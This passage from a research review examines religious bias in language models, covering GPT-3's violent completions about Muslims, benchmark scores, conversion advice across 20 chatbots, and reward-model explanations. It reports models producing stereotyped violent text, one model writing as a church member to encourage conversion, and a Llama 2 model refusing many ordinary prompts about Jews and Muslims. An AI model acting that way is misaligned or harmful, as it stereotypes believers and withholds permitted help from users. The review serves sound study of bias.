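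The violent completions also differed in theme. Hemmatian and Varshney read all of them and counted the recurring themes. Some completions had more than one.

| Theme | Muslim | Christian | Hindu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Bombs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate shooting | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Turning oneself in to the police | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Armed robbery | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Domestic violence | 6 | 3 | 3 |

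Armed robbery was about equally common in completions about all three religions, while terrorism and bombs appeared only in those about Muslims. This stereotype is more specific than "Muslims are violent", and a test that only counts violent completions would miss it. The association was sometimes strong enough to produce nonsense. In one completion, Muslims attacked a "Christian mosque". In another, a Muslim walked into a church with a bomb, followed by the claim that this could never happen because Muslims are not allowed into churches.

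### ChatGPT

In a follow-up, *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) compared InstructGPT with ChatGPT. They used 1,200 prompts with religious labels and 960 with invented names, and let the models write as much as possible. Raters again checked who had committed each violent act. Their agreement averaged .72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A completion was placed in a violent category if at least one rater said it belonged there.

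ChatGPT wrote violent completions about as often as InstructGPT when the prompt contained a name. When it contained a label, ChatGPT's bias against Muslims was much stronger than InstructGPT's but still weaker than GPT-3's. Hemmatian and colleagues describe the overall bias as "many times stronger", but a rate that starts near zero can multiply and still be fairly low. For example, a tenfold increase from 2.5% would give 25%, well below GPT-3's 66%.

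ChatGPT was the newer model, and Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that later development undid much of the earlier reduction in bias. They did not identify which change was responsible, and OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT many times since 2023.

### Multiple-choice tests of recent models

Developers now often test for bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of 58,492 questions in 11 categories, including religion. Each question describes a situation involving two people and asks which of them did something. In the ambiguous version, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. The disambiguated version adds the missing information.

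One of the religion questions is about violence. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) quotes a version in which the police question a Muslim man and a Jewish man about a shooting, and the model is asked who was responsible. A model that picks the Muslim man without evidence is relying on the stereotype.

Recent models rarely make this kind of mistake. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 89.9% of the disambiguated ones. Its bias score on the disambiguated questions was −0.91%, meaning it was slightly more likely to withhold a correct answer when that answer confirmed a stereotype.

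These scores combine all the categories, and religion is a small one. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drew a random sample of 200 BBQ questions, and only two were about religion. A model could get both wrong and lose just one percentage point. A score of 100% means there were no errors in any category, so the result on ambiguous questions is good evidence about religion too. The result on disambiguated questions is less informative, because the errors could be concentrated in any category.

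*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gives separate scores by category for Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with 22 combinations of prompts. On ambiguous questions about religion, the bias score ranged from 0.06 to 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is unbiased. Under the benchmark's usual definition, 0.11 means that answers fitting a stereotype outnumbered answers contradicting one by 11 per 100 questions. For race and ethnicity, the score was 0 with every combination.

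So at least one model from 2026 still jumped to stereotypical conclusions about religion, though it had stopped doing so about race. But the religion category covers stereotypes about several religious groups, including Jews, so the score doesn't show whether the model treated Muslims as violent. On disambiguated questions about religion, Sonnet 4.6 leaned against the stereotypes, with scores between −0.17 and −0.11.

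The benchmark may wrongly count some answers to disambiguated questions as errors. The full version of the shooting question adds that the police arrested one of the men and that the other will testify against him. The benchmark's correct answer is the arrested man. One model answered "unknown" because there had been no verdict. More than one human evaluator agreed with that answer, and the researchers dropped the question.

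### Stories and social media posts

Choosing an unbiased answer from a list is easier than writing without bias, because the list suggests what the test is about. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified a scenario, such as a job interview, and one attribute of the main character, such as religion. Three models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together at least twice as often as expected, and 247 people in the UK judged whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

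Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are close to perfect on BBQ. In 12 of the 23 models, Jewish characters worked in finance unusually often, so at least one old religious stereotype still appears in stories by models that pass the standard test. The models also rated stereotypes about religion as less harmful than people did.

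The extracted characteristics included jobs, education and income, but not violence. If a model had often portrayed Muslim characters as terrorists, this analysis would not have detected it. The stories are public, so other researchers could search them for violent plots.

*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six models with 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. In every language, each model's choices were more lopsided for religion than for gender or race. The measure doesn't show which faith fared worse. But like the result for Sonnet 4.6, the finding suggests that developers have made less progress on religion than on race.

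### No sound repeat of the GPT-3 experiment

None of these tests measures how often a model from 2025 or 2026 writes violent text about Muslims compared with Christians. Developers' own reports do not measure this either. The bias section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists only one test, on whether the model is fair to its own users. *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, from August 2026, cites four studies to show that models associate Islam with violence. Two are from 2020 and 2021, and two are from 2025. One of the 2025 studies, on language and text-to-image models, tested systems that were already old, such as BERT and GPT-4.

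*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports that reasoning strengthens models' association of Muslims with violence and that AI agents treat Muslims worse than others on identical evidence. These claims can't yet be relied on, because the caption of the main results table describes its numbers as "illustrative placeholders" and the results in the text don't match the abstract.

A proper repeat would need far more than 100 completions if violent completions are now as rare as they were in InstructGPT. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 for each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 2.5% for Muslims from 1% for Christians. They would need to test names as well as labels, because most of the bias in InstructGPT appeared with names.

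### Associations inside the models

A model might keep an association that seldom appears in its answers. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, looked for such associations inside five small models: GPT-2, three versions of Google's Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept.

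Simbeck and Mahran entered sentences such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church" and recorded the 20 features that responded most strongly to each. They then counted how many of a religion's features also responded to prompts about terrorism, and divided that count by the average for all five religions:

index = (features shared with terrorism ÷ average for the five religions) × 100

In Llama 3.1 8B, Islam shared 12 features with terrorism, Hinduism shared 10, and Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism shared 11 each. The average was 11, so the index for Islam was 12 ÷ 11 × 100, or 109. Islam had the highest index in all five models, with values up to 122.

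The consistency across models is more impressive than the size of the differences. In Llama, Islam was ahead of Christianity by a single feature. The highest index, for one of the Gemma models, is doubtful because two of the paper's figures contradict each other. The paper reports that all the religious prompts together activated 18 different features in that model, but that Islam alone shared 22 with terrorism.

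A second test gave a more mixed result. Simbeck and Mahran searched for crime-related words in the texts that most strongly activated each religion's features. In Llama, these words appeared in 4.44% of the texts for Hinduism, 3.23% of those for Islam and 2.52% of those for Christianity. Hinduism also had the highest figure in GPT-2, while Islam had the highest in all three Gemma models.

Llama 3.1 8B was also the Llama model in the word association study, where "muslim" had a higher valence than "christian". The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and the evidence from the features is weak. But if both results are right, the model rates Muslims more positively than Christians overall and still connects Islam slightly more closely with terrorism.

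### How the stereotype can coexist with a positive valence

Valence summarizes all the associations of a label, while a stereotype can be a single strong one. Suppose a model gives 100 replies to "muslim" and 100 to "christian":

| Reply | Valence of the reply | Replies to "muslim" | Replies to "christian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| peace | 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| prayer | 0.7 | 50 | 60 |
| sin | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
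| terrorism | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

The average valence of the replies to "muslim" is (40 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.1) ÷ 100, or 0.72. For "christian", it is (20 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2) ÷ 100, or 0.64. "Muslim" scores higher even though "terrorism" makes up a tenth of its replies and none of those to "christian". Replacing those ten replies with "prayer" would raise the average only to 0.78.

Abramski and colleagues' regression can also obscure a stereotype. "Terrorism" is only one of thousands of words, so it has little influence on the slope, however strongly "muslim" activates it. A strong link would also pass some activation to related words such as "bomb" and "attack", lowering the score further, but thousands of pleasant or neutral words could still outweigh them.

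The pleasant associations, such as the link between "muslim" and "prayer", may not help much when the subject is violence. Stanford HAI gives the example of a program that summarizes a news story about Muslim victims of an attack and wrongly describes them as the attackers.

Researchers could check directly for the stereotype in Mistral and Llama 3, the models that showed the reversal, by counting how often they produced words such as "terrorist" or "bomb" in response to "muslim" in the existing word association data. They could then compare these counts with those for "christian" and with people's replies.

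## Do current chatbots favour one faith in advice and decisions?

Chatbots favour Catholicism when users ask whether to change religion, but they do not clearly favour Christians in general over Muslims. In May 2026, researchers reported that all 20 models they tested supported joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, while support for joining and leaving Islam was about equal on average. The balance for Islam seems to reflect caution about both joining and leaving. Models endorsed becoming a Sunni Muslim about half as often as becoming a Catholic, and becoming an Evangelical Protestant almost as rarely. Good evidence is much scarcer on whether a person's religion changes a model's decisions about jobs, loans or asylum.

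Even a slight bias towards one faith in a chatbot's religious advice could reach many people. According to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026), OpenAI counts about 70 million questions about religion a week, of which 45% (roughly 31 million) concern Islam and 34% (roughly 24 million) Christianity. Probably only a small share come from people thinking of converting.

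### The conversion study

In the study by Israelsen and colleagues, a simulated user asked 20 models about leaving a lifelong religion for another. The user gave no reasons, and the models had no user profile or earlier conversation. The study covered 14 categories: Catholics, Evangelical Protestants, Mainline Protestants, Sunni Muslims, Shiite Muslims, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. There were 182 possible changes from one category to another (14 × 13), so the 20 models gave 3,640 answers in total.

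The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. They included two Llama 4 models and two Mistral models, successors to the small models that rated "muslim" above "christian" in the word association study.

GPT 5.4, one of the 20 models, then scored every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For example, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 2 for its answer to a Catholic who felt drawn to Buddhism. It said the user could meditate without abandoning Catholicism, and warned against "spiritual tourism". It scored 7 for its answer to a Buddhist who felt drawn to Catholicism, which called it brave to listen to the feeling and suggested that the feeling might be what Christians call grace.

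Grok answered from a somewhat Catholic point of view both times, since it also advised the Catholic to pray about the decision. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 went further when answering an agnostic who was interested in the Latter-day Saints. It wrote as a member of the church, using "we", and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn more.

### Support for joining and for leaving

A model's support for joining a religion is its average score on the 13 answers to people drawn to that religion. Its support for leaving is its average score on the 13 answers to people who already belong. Israelsen and colleagues call the difference directional preference:

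directional preference = support for joining − support for leaving

Here is a version with three religions. The first two scores are Grok's, and the other four are invented.

| Change the user is considering | Score |
|---|---|
| Catholic to Buddhist | 2 |
| Buddhist to Catholic | 7 |
| Catholic to Sunni Muslim | 3 |
| Sunni Muslim to Catholic | 5 |
| Buddhist to Sunni Muslim | 4 |
| Sunni Muslim to Buddhist | 4 |

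Support for joining Catholicism is (7 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6, and support for leaving it is (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the directional preference is +3.5. For Sunni Islam, it is (3 + 4) ÷ 2 − (5 + 4) ÷ 2 = −1. For Buddhism, it is (2 + 4) ÷ 2 − (7 + 4) ÷ 2 = −2.5.

The three preferences always add up to zero because every answer counts once towards joining one religion and once towards leaving another. A model therefore can't favour every religion on this measure, even if it encourages every move. Each religion's score also depends on which others are in the test. Sunni Islam scores −1 here but would score 0 without Catholicism, because the model treated moves between Islam and Buddhism the same in both directions.

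In the real study, only three of the 13 alternatives to Sunni Islam were Catholic or Protestant, so a Muslim category's directional preference mostly reflects comparisons with Jews, Hindus, atheists and others. A direct comparison of Christians and Muslims would use only the 12 changes between the three Catholic and Protestant categories and the two Muslim ones, or 240 answers across the 20 models. The data is on the researchers' website, so this would be easy to calculate.

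### Catholics, Protestants and Muslims

Israelsen and colleagues found that all 20 models supported joining Catholicism more than leaving it. The models nearly always supported joining and were neutral on average about leaving. For the Muslim categories, and for Jews, Hindus and Buddhists, they supported joining and leaving about equally on average.

Results for other Christian groups varied. The Catholic magazine America describes mainline Protestants as "somewhat" favoured and Latter-day Saints as somewhat disfavoured. All 20 models gave more support to leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than to joining them. The study counts Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses as minority religions, although both consider themselves Christian. Including them in a Christian average would make the models look much less favourable to Christians.

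Near-symmetry could mean that models' answers are equally favourable to joining and leaving Islam, or equally wary of both. Premier Christian News' *Study finds AI shows bias in religious responses* helps to distinguish these possibilities by listing how often models gave a positive answer, from cautious approval to telling the user to join.

| Category | Joining compared with leaving | Positive answers |
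|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Leaving favoured | 70% |
| Bahá'í | Joining favoured | 63% |
| Catholic | Joining favoured | 61% |
| Sunni Muslim | About equal | 32% |
| Jehovah's Witness | Leaving strongly favoured | 3.1% |

The average across all categories was about 45%, so models gave less support than usual to becoming a Sunni Muslim. If support for leaving Islam was about the same as support for joining it, then support for leaving must also have been unusually low. By contrast, models readily endorsed becoming agnostic, but they endorsed leaving agnosticism even more readily, so it counts as disfavoured. The two columns may not match exactly, because the percentages come from an announcement that covered 14 models rather than 20.

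For someone deciding whether to join a religion, the percentages are probably more relevant than the directional preferences. A person drawn to Catholicism was nearly twice as likely to get a positive answer as a person drawn to Sunni Islam. But people drawn to Evangelical Protestantism got a positive answer only 33% of the time, almost the same rate as for Sunni Islam, which suggests that the models were not simply favouring Christianity.

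Averages across models can also hide strong preferences. Buddhism was near symmetry overall only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it. A supermajority of models leaned the same way on only five of the 14 categories, including Catholics, Jehovah's Witnesses and atheists. Only two other categories reached that level of agreement, so at least two of the Sunni, Shiite, Evangelical and Mainline categories lacked it.

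The published answers about Islam also vary in tone. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 told an Evangelical drawn to Sunni Islam that many people had taken this path and found peace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Buddhist considering the same move that the two religions have fundamentally different foundations, and cautioned against letting anyone pressure them either way. Because these answers went to different users, they are better evidence of the two models' styles than of their views of Islam.

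### Differences between models

The religions involved explained 30.2% of the variation in scores. The model explained 14.8%, because some models are more encouraging than others whatever the religion. The interaction between model and religion explained another 21.1%, so models often disagreed about which religions to encourage. A user's choice of chatbot could therefore matter nearly as much as the religion they ask about. Israelsen and colleagues take the differences between models as a sign that post-training shapes these preferences.

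Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of religion, while most of the others tended to encourage them. Neither tendency is a preference for a particular faith, because a model whose answers all scored 3, or all scored 6, would have a directional preference of zero for every religion.

At least one chatbot, Grok, seems to favour several Christian groups. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven model by a wide margin. For every religion, more than 20% of its answers were strongly encouraging or strongly discouraging (a score of 1, 2, 6 or 7). Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated religions most evenly of the six models examined in detail. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) also names Anthropic's and Meta's models as the least biased, and describes Grok as strongly favouring Catholics and Protestants.

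Israelsen and colleagues emphasize that every model showed some asymmetry, which is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds because random variation can only raise their measure. The measure averages the sizes of a model's directional preferences and ignores their signs. If a perfectly even-handed model's scores varied at random with a standard deviation of one point, and it gave 13 answers about joining each religion and 13 about leaving it, its asymmetry would come out at about 0.3 instead of 0.

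The unanimous preference for Catholicism is far harder to put down to chance. If each model had leaned one way or the other at random, all 20 would favour Catholicism about one time in a million. The models aren't fully independent, since they learned from similar text and some share a developer, but that would explain a shared preference, not cast doubt on it.

The newest models in the study included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer ones since. The result for Catholicism, which was the same for every model tested, has a good chance of holding for those too. A result for a single model is less likely to last, since Grok 4.20 differed so much even from the two other Grok models tested.

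### Checks on the scoring

To check GPT 5.4's scores, Israelsen and colleagues had six people rate 28 of the answers. The agreement between GPT 5.4's scores and the people's average ratings was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and 88% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. This is reassuring, but agreement would probably be lower on a typical batch, where most answers are moderate. The sample contained four answers at each point on GPT 5.4's scale, so extreme answers were as common as moderate ones, and it is easy to agree that a glowing answer is more encouraging than a harsh one.

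GPT 5.4 rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers about 0.8 points more encouraging than people did. Such an error mostly doesn't affect comparisons between religions, because it raises a model's measured support for joining and leaving by the same amount and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

A scoring error that depended on the religion would not cancel out. GPT 5.4 scored three of the published answers to people considering Islam 6, 5 and 4, while the human averages were 4.8, 4.5 and 3.0. If GPT 5.4 overrated answers about joining Islam more than answers about joining other faiths, the models' real support for joining Islam would be lower than the study found, and the apparent balance would be a slight preference against Islam. But GPT 5.4 also overrated many answers about other faiths, and three examples are far too few to tell whether the error depended on the religion.

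The researchers also tried versions in which the user had already decided to convert, had never been very religious, or had a supportive family. These changes moved the scores a little, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The test covered only Catholics, Jews, Jehovah's Witnesses and atheists, so it doesn't show whether the balance for Muslims would hold with different wording.

### When an asymmetry is not a bias

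Religions differ in how open they are to new members, how much commitment they demand and how much they affect family life, so Israelsen and colleagues do not treat every asymmetry as a bias. GPT 5.4 warned a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that members can face shunning if they later disagree. It was more encouraging to a Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity. A well-informed friend could easily give the same advice, so the difference is not necessarily prejudice.

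Answers about leaving Islam present a similar problem. Leaving Islam is a crime in some countries and can provoke hostility from family. A model that urged caution for these reasons would support leaving Islam less, which would make it look more favourable to Islam on the directional measure. To separate concern about consequences from a preference between faiths, researchers could specify that the user lives somewhere safe and has supportive relatives, and see whether the asymmetry remains.

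Five of the six researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The sixth is at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the study. The researchers belong to a consortium, CEFE-AI, that also includes Baylor University (Baptist), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish), but no Muslim university.

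These affiliations matter because the choice of categories affects every religion's directional preference, and a Muslim partner might have chosen different categories. They are not a good reason to dismiss the main result, because a team mostly from a Latter-day Saint university seems unlikely to have produced a unanimous preference for Catholicism, by accident or design.

### Leaving religion out of advice

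A chatbot can also treat believers badly by never mentioning religion when it would help. For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, David Wingate of Brigham Young University and colleagues from the same consortium built the AllFaith benchmark to measure this. It contains 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage, honesty and the meaning of life. Most came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and none is directly about religion. In one, a user asks whether to end an affair with a co-worker.

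The team asked 27 models each question once, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the answers for any mention of a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader. On average, only 8.4% of answers mentioned any of these.

To find out what people expect, the researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans. Each person rated ten questions on whether an answer in an ordinary conversation would refer to religion. The average rating was around the middle of the scale, which meant "maybe". Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) compares the two sets of results by topic:

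| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | 59% | 16% |
| Family | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

The 8.4% figure understates how often models mention religion in general, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. One of the questions that people associated with religion was how old the universe is. GPT 5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and did not mention creation stories, which seems like a perfectly good answer.

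The scoring may also be stricter than the researchers intended. In one published example, a user asks what to do after a year of mistakes, and GPT 5.4 suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader, and suggesting one should have earned full marks, but the answer counted as having no religious content.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* concludes that models bring up religion more for abstract questions than for practical ones such as grief, but its results are inconsistent on this. One passage lists grief among the topics where models mentioned religion most, and another lists it among those where they mentioned it least. The percentages by topic match the first passage. It is safer to conclude that models mention religion less than people expect on every topic than to rank the topics.

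The benchmark cannot show whether models favour Christians or Muslims, because it gives the same credit for suggesting a priest as for suggesting an imam. A model could score highly by recommending churches to everyone. A useful next step would be to count which religions the answers mention, particularly when users have not said what they believe.

The results suggest that a preference for Christianity or Islam may not be the main problem in everyday advice, since most answers mention neither. This doesn't mean that chatbots generally prefer secular views, because in the conversion study they supported leaving atheism and agnosticism more than joining them. They seem to avoid religion unless the user mentions it, and then to treat it with respect.

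Brown (2026) describes another kind of problem in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, a report on both studies for the Canadian magazine *Broadview*. Raza Merchant, who built a chatbot for Shia Muslims, told Brown that general chatbots know about Islam but often lack the context to answer a Shia user accurately. Neither of the consortium's studies would detect this, because a model could warmly encourage someone to become a Shia Muslim and still explain the religion as a Sunni would.

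### Financial advice

The most direct way to test for unequal treatment is to change a person's religion and nothing else. Khan and colleagues did this with financial advice in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok play an adviser talking to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious, which gave 16 combinations, and the researchers collected 432 conversations.

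Only 12% to 18% of the advice had no religious framing. When the adviser and the client shared a religion, the advice almost always referred to it. Non-religious clients often received advice that appealed to the adviser's faith. Gemini used more religious framing than Grok, and ChatGPT used about as much as Grok. Advice about life insurance contained stronger religious language than advice about shares, perhaps because life insurance involves death and family.

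Khan and colleagues studied the language of the advice, not its substance, so a Christian and a Muslim might have received the same recommendation in different words. These numbers therefore don't mean that more than 80% of clients got worse advice. The prompts also stated the religion of both people, which a model could reasonably treat as a hint that religion mattered.

Treating both clients identically might not be the right goal. Many Muslims avoid paying or receiving interest, so a Muslim buying a house might want to hear about alternatives to an ordinary mortgage, which would be irrelevant to most Christians. But a model that assumes every Muslim wants Islamic finance will be wrong about some, and could steer them away from a cheaper loan. Asking clients whether they want to avoid interest would prevent both mistakes.

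### Jobs, loans and asylum claims

Bai and colleagues' paired decision test used the choice between a party and a religious service. Decisions about jobs, loans and asylum have more serious consequences and are easier to compare, because the outcome is a score or a yes or no. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) studied high-stakes decisions earlier, but varied people's race, gender and age and not their religion, according to Mohammad and Sheikh.

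Mohammad and Sheikh designed a benchmark, MIRAGE, partly to fill this gap. A model receives a case file and a set of rules, and has to score a job applicant, recommend whether to approve a loan, summarize a refugee's claim, or decide whether to remove a post from a website. Each file has five versions, which differ only in the phrase that identifies the person as Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The evidence is deliberately borderline, so the rules allow either decision.

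Borderline cases are a sensible choice because even a biased model may recommend an obviously qualified applicant, and the test would then miss the bias. Refugee claims are the most interesting part of the design because the model doesn't decide them but could still influence the official who does, for instance by leaving out a supporting detail.

MIRAGE does not yet provide evidence for or against unequal treatment, because its main results are placeholders. Its main measure of decisions also cannot show which group a model favours, because it averages the size of the gap between the Muslim version and the other version of each case, ignoring direction. If a model gives a Muslim applicant 0.6 and a Christian 0.5 in one case, and the reverse in the next, the average gap is 10 percentage points even though neither group has done better overall. The benchmark also includes a signed measure,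 in which these two cases would cancel out, so it is the better measure of a preference between Christians and Muslims.

### Debates and forced choices

Demidova and colleagues (2024) had models simulate debates between Christians, Muslims, Jews and Hindus and choose a winner. According to a summary in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Christians won disproportionately often, whether the prompt was in English, Arabic or Russian.

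The result in Arabic is the most surprising, because most Arabic speakers are Muslims and Arabic text about religion presumably reflects that. Models may carry over what they learned in English, which makes up much of their training data. That data may also contain better-rehearsed arguments for Christianity than for the other religions. In that case, a Christian victory would show which side the model can argue best, and the model might still treat Muslim users as well as Christian ones.

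The Faith Response Index (2025), a website of uncertain authorship, describes Islam as the only faith that every model it tested framed negatively. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 chose secular options over religious ones 83% of the time for things like trauma support. The claim about Islam is hard to reconcile with the near-symmetry in the conversion study, and it deserves much less weight than that study unless researchers with a published method can reproduce it.

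## Why would a model rate Muslims above Christians?

Post-training probably explains why language models rate "muslim" higher than people do, but nobody has shown why two of them rate it above "christian". Abramski and colleagues suggest over-correction, where training against a bias pushes models into the opposite bias, which is plausible but untested. A side effect of the measurement is about as likely, and the models' habit of replying with definitions could also contribute. Favourable training text is the weakest explanation, because studies of large text collections find more negative language about Islam than about Christianity. The mostly Western human sample helps explain why the result looks like a reversal, but not why the models rate "muslim" above "christian".

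All three models scored "muslim" higher than people did, but only Mistral and Llama 3 scored it above "christian". An explanation for the first result may not explain the second. If training removed every hostile remark about both groups, the score for "muslim" would rise more, because there were more hostile remarks about Muslims to remove. That would close the gap between the two labels, but it wouldn't explain why two models scored "muslim" higher than "christian".

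### How over-correction would work

Post-training often relies on a reward model, a separate program that scores a chatbot's replies. Developers show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that it produces replies with higher scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula linking the scores r to people's choices:

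probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the reward model gives a neutral reply a score of 1, an insult about Christians 0 and an insult about Muslims −2. It then predicts that people will prefer the neutral reply to the insult about Christians 73% of the time, and to the insult about Muslims 95% of the time. Training on these scores would discourage the chatbot from both insults, but more strongly from the one about Muslims.

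Developers could easily have produced scores like these by over-correcting for bias against Muslims. GPT-3's violent completions about Muslims were well known, and people who rate replies may consider an insult to a minority more harmful than one to a majority. But for over-correction to explain the scores, training a model not to insult Muslims would also have to make it connect the word "muslim" with pleasant words in a word game where an insult was never likely.

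If over-correction is the cause, versions of Mistral and Llama 3 that have only been pretrained should rank the labels in the same order as people do, and the post-trained versions should reverse that order. Post-training should also raise the ratings of other groups that developers try to protect.

### Models before and after post-training

Abramski and colleagues tested one version of each model, so their data can't show what post-training changed. A few older studies did compare versions, though with different measures.

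*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) compares three versions of GPT-3: the original, one trained further on texts that expressed chosen values, and a control trained further on other texts. The researchers had each version continue phrases such as "Muslims are" and looked at the descriptive words it used most.

| Version | Top words for "Muslim" | Top words for "Jewish" |
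|---|---|---|
| Original | "Brotherhood" | A derogatory term, "Holocaust" |
| Control | "Terrorist" (larger models) | Derogatory terms (many models) |
| Trained on chosen values | "Heterosexual" | "Intelligent" |

Extra training alone did not remove the hostile words in the control version, so the content of the texts made the difference. "Intelligent" is a small example of what over-correction might look like, since a flattering stereotype about Jews replaced insults. Nothing similar happened for Muslims, as "heterosexual" is an odd description but hardly a compliment. A single top word is also weak evidence about the rest of a model's associations.

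*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured how positively Anthropic's models wrote about racial and religious groups before and after training on human preferences. The trained models were much more positive about all the groups, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether the differences between groups had changed. On a separate test of gender bias, the trained models' biases correlated very strongly with those of the original models.

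Training that makes a model more positive about everyone explains the higher score for "muslim" better than it explains the reversal, because it can raise a low-scoring group a long way without changing the order. The change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT did not reverse the order either, since the few violent completions that remained in the test with religious labels were all about Muslims.

The most useful next step would be to repeat the word association test on the pretrained and post-trained versions of Mistral and Llama 3. Mistral and Meta have released the pretrained versions, and the models are small enough to run cheaply. A pretrained model continues text and may ignore instructions, so researchers would need to give it a list of examples, such as "sea: water, beach, sun", and use the same format for the post-trained version.

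If the pretrained versions already put "muslim" first, post-training did not create the reversal. If only the post-trained versions do, post-training is responsible, but it may have changed the style of the replies rather than corrected a bias. Researchers could test this by post-training two copies of one model, one with examples about religion and one without.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models show more directly what post-training encourages. Elle tested seven that anyone can download. On the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), two tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, two tended to prefer "unknown", and the other three were better at picking whichever answer was correct.

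In another test, the models scored possible continuations of a sentence about an Arab man from the Middle East. One continuation described him as a pacifist and another as probably a terrorist. The test covers gender, race, religion and profession. One model, UltraRM, preferred stereotyped continuations for every group tested. A chatbot trained with UltraRM could become more prejudiced.

Elle also compared the reward models' opinions with American survey answers. They most closely matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. The South is heavily Christian, so this would be surprising if reward models generally favoured Islam over Christianity. But Mistral and Meta may have used quite different reward models, and the seven in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

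Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found an effect that almost looks like the opposite of over-correction. They had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. One model scored words such as "love" and "wonder" highly and names for some minorities near the bottom, alongside crimes and slurs.

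They then compared the models' scores with rankings from a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The site's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd out of about 7,500 items, while the models ranked them around 6,591st on average. The site's users are not a representative sample, but the difference is very large.

One model gave "Jews" some of its lowest scores both as an answer to the question about the greatest thing and as an answer to one about the worst thing. If the model had simply learned to associate Jews with bad things, it should have scored the word highly on the second question, so a negative association does not fully explain these scores. The researchers suggest that training against harmful replies led the model to treat any mention of certain groups as risky, even a positive one.

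Training against hostility can therefore produce avoidance instead of warmth. A chatbot can avoid mentioning a group in ordinary conversation, but not when it has to give three words in reply to the cue "muslim". Bland, factual words are then the safest reply, and they would raise the valence of "muslim" even though they don't flatter Muslims.

Researchers could test for over-correction directly by taking thousands of insults and compliments about Muslims, replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in each, and comparing the reward models' scores. If the models penalized insults about Muslims more but scored the compliments equally, that would support uneven protection as the explanation. Higher scores for compliments about Muslims would be better evidence that the models had over-corrected and favor Muslims.

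### Uneven caution

Llama models show signs of training that treated religions differently. In the emotion study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, one Llama 2 model refused 55.61% of the prompts about Jews and 31.75% of those about Muslims, but almost none about people with no religion. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.

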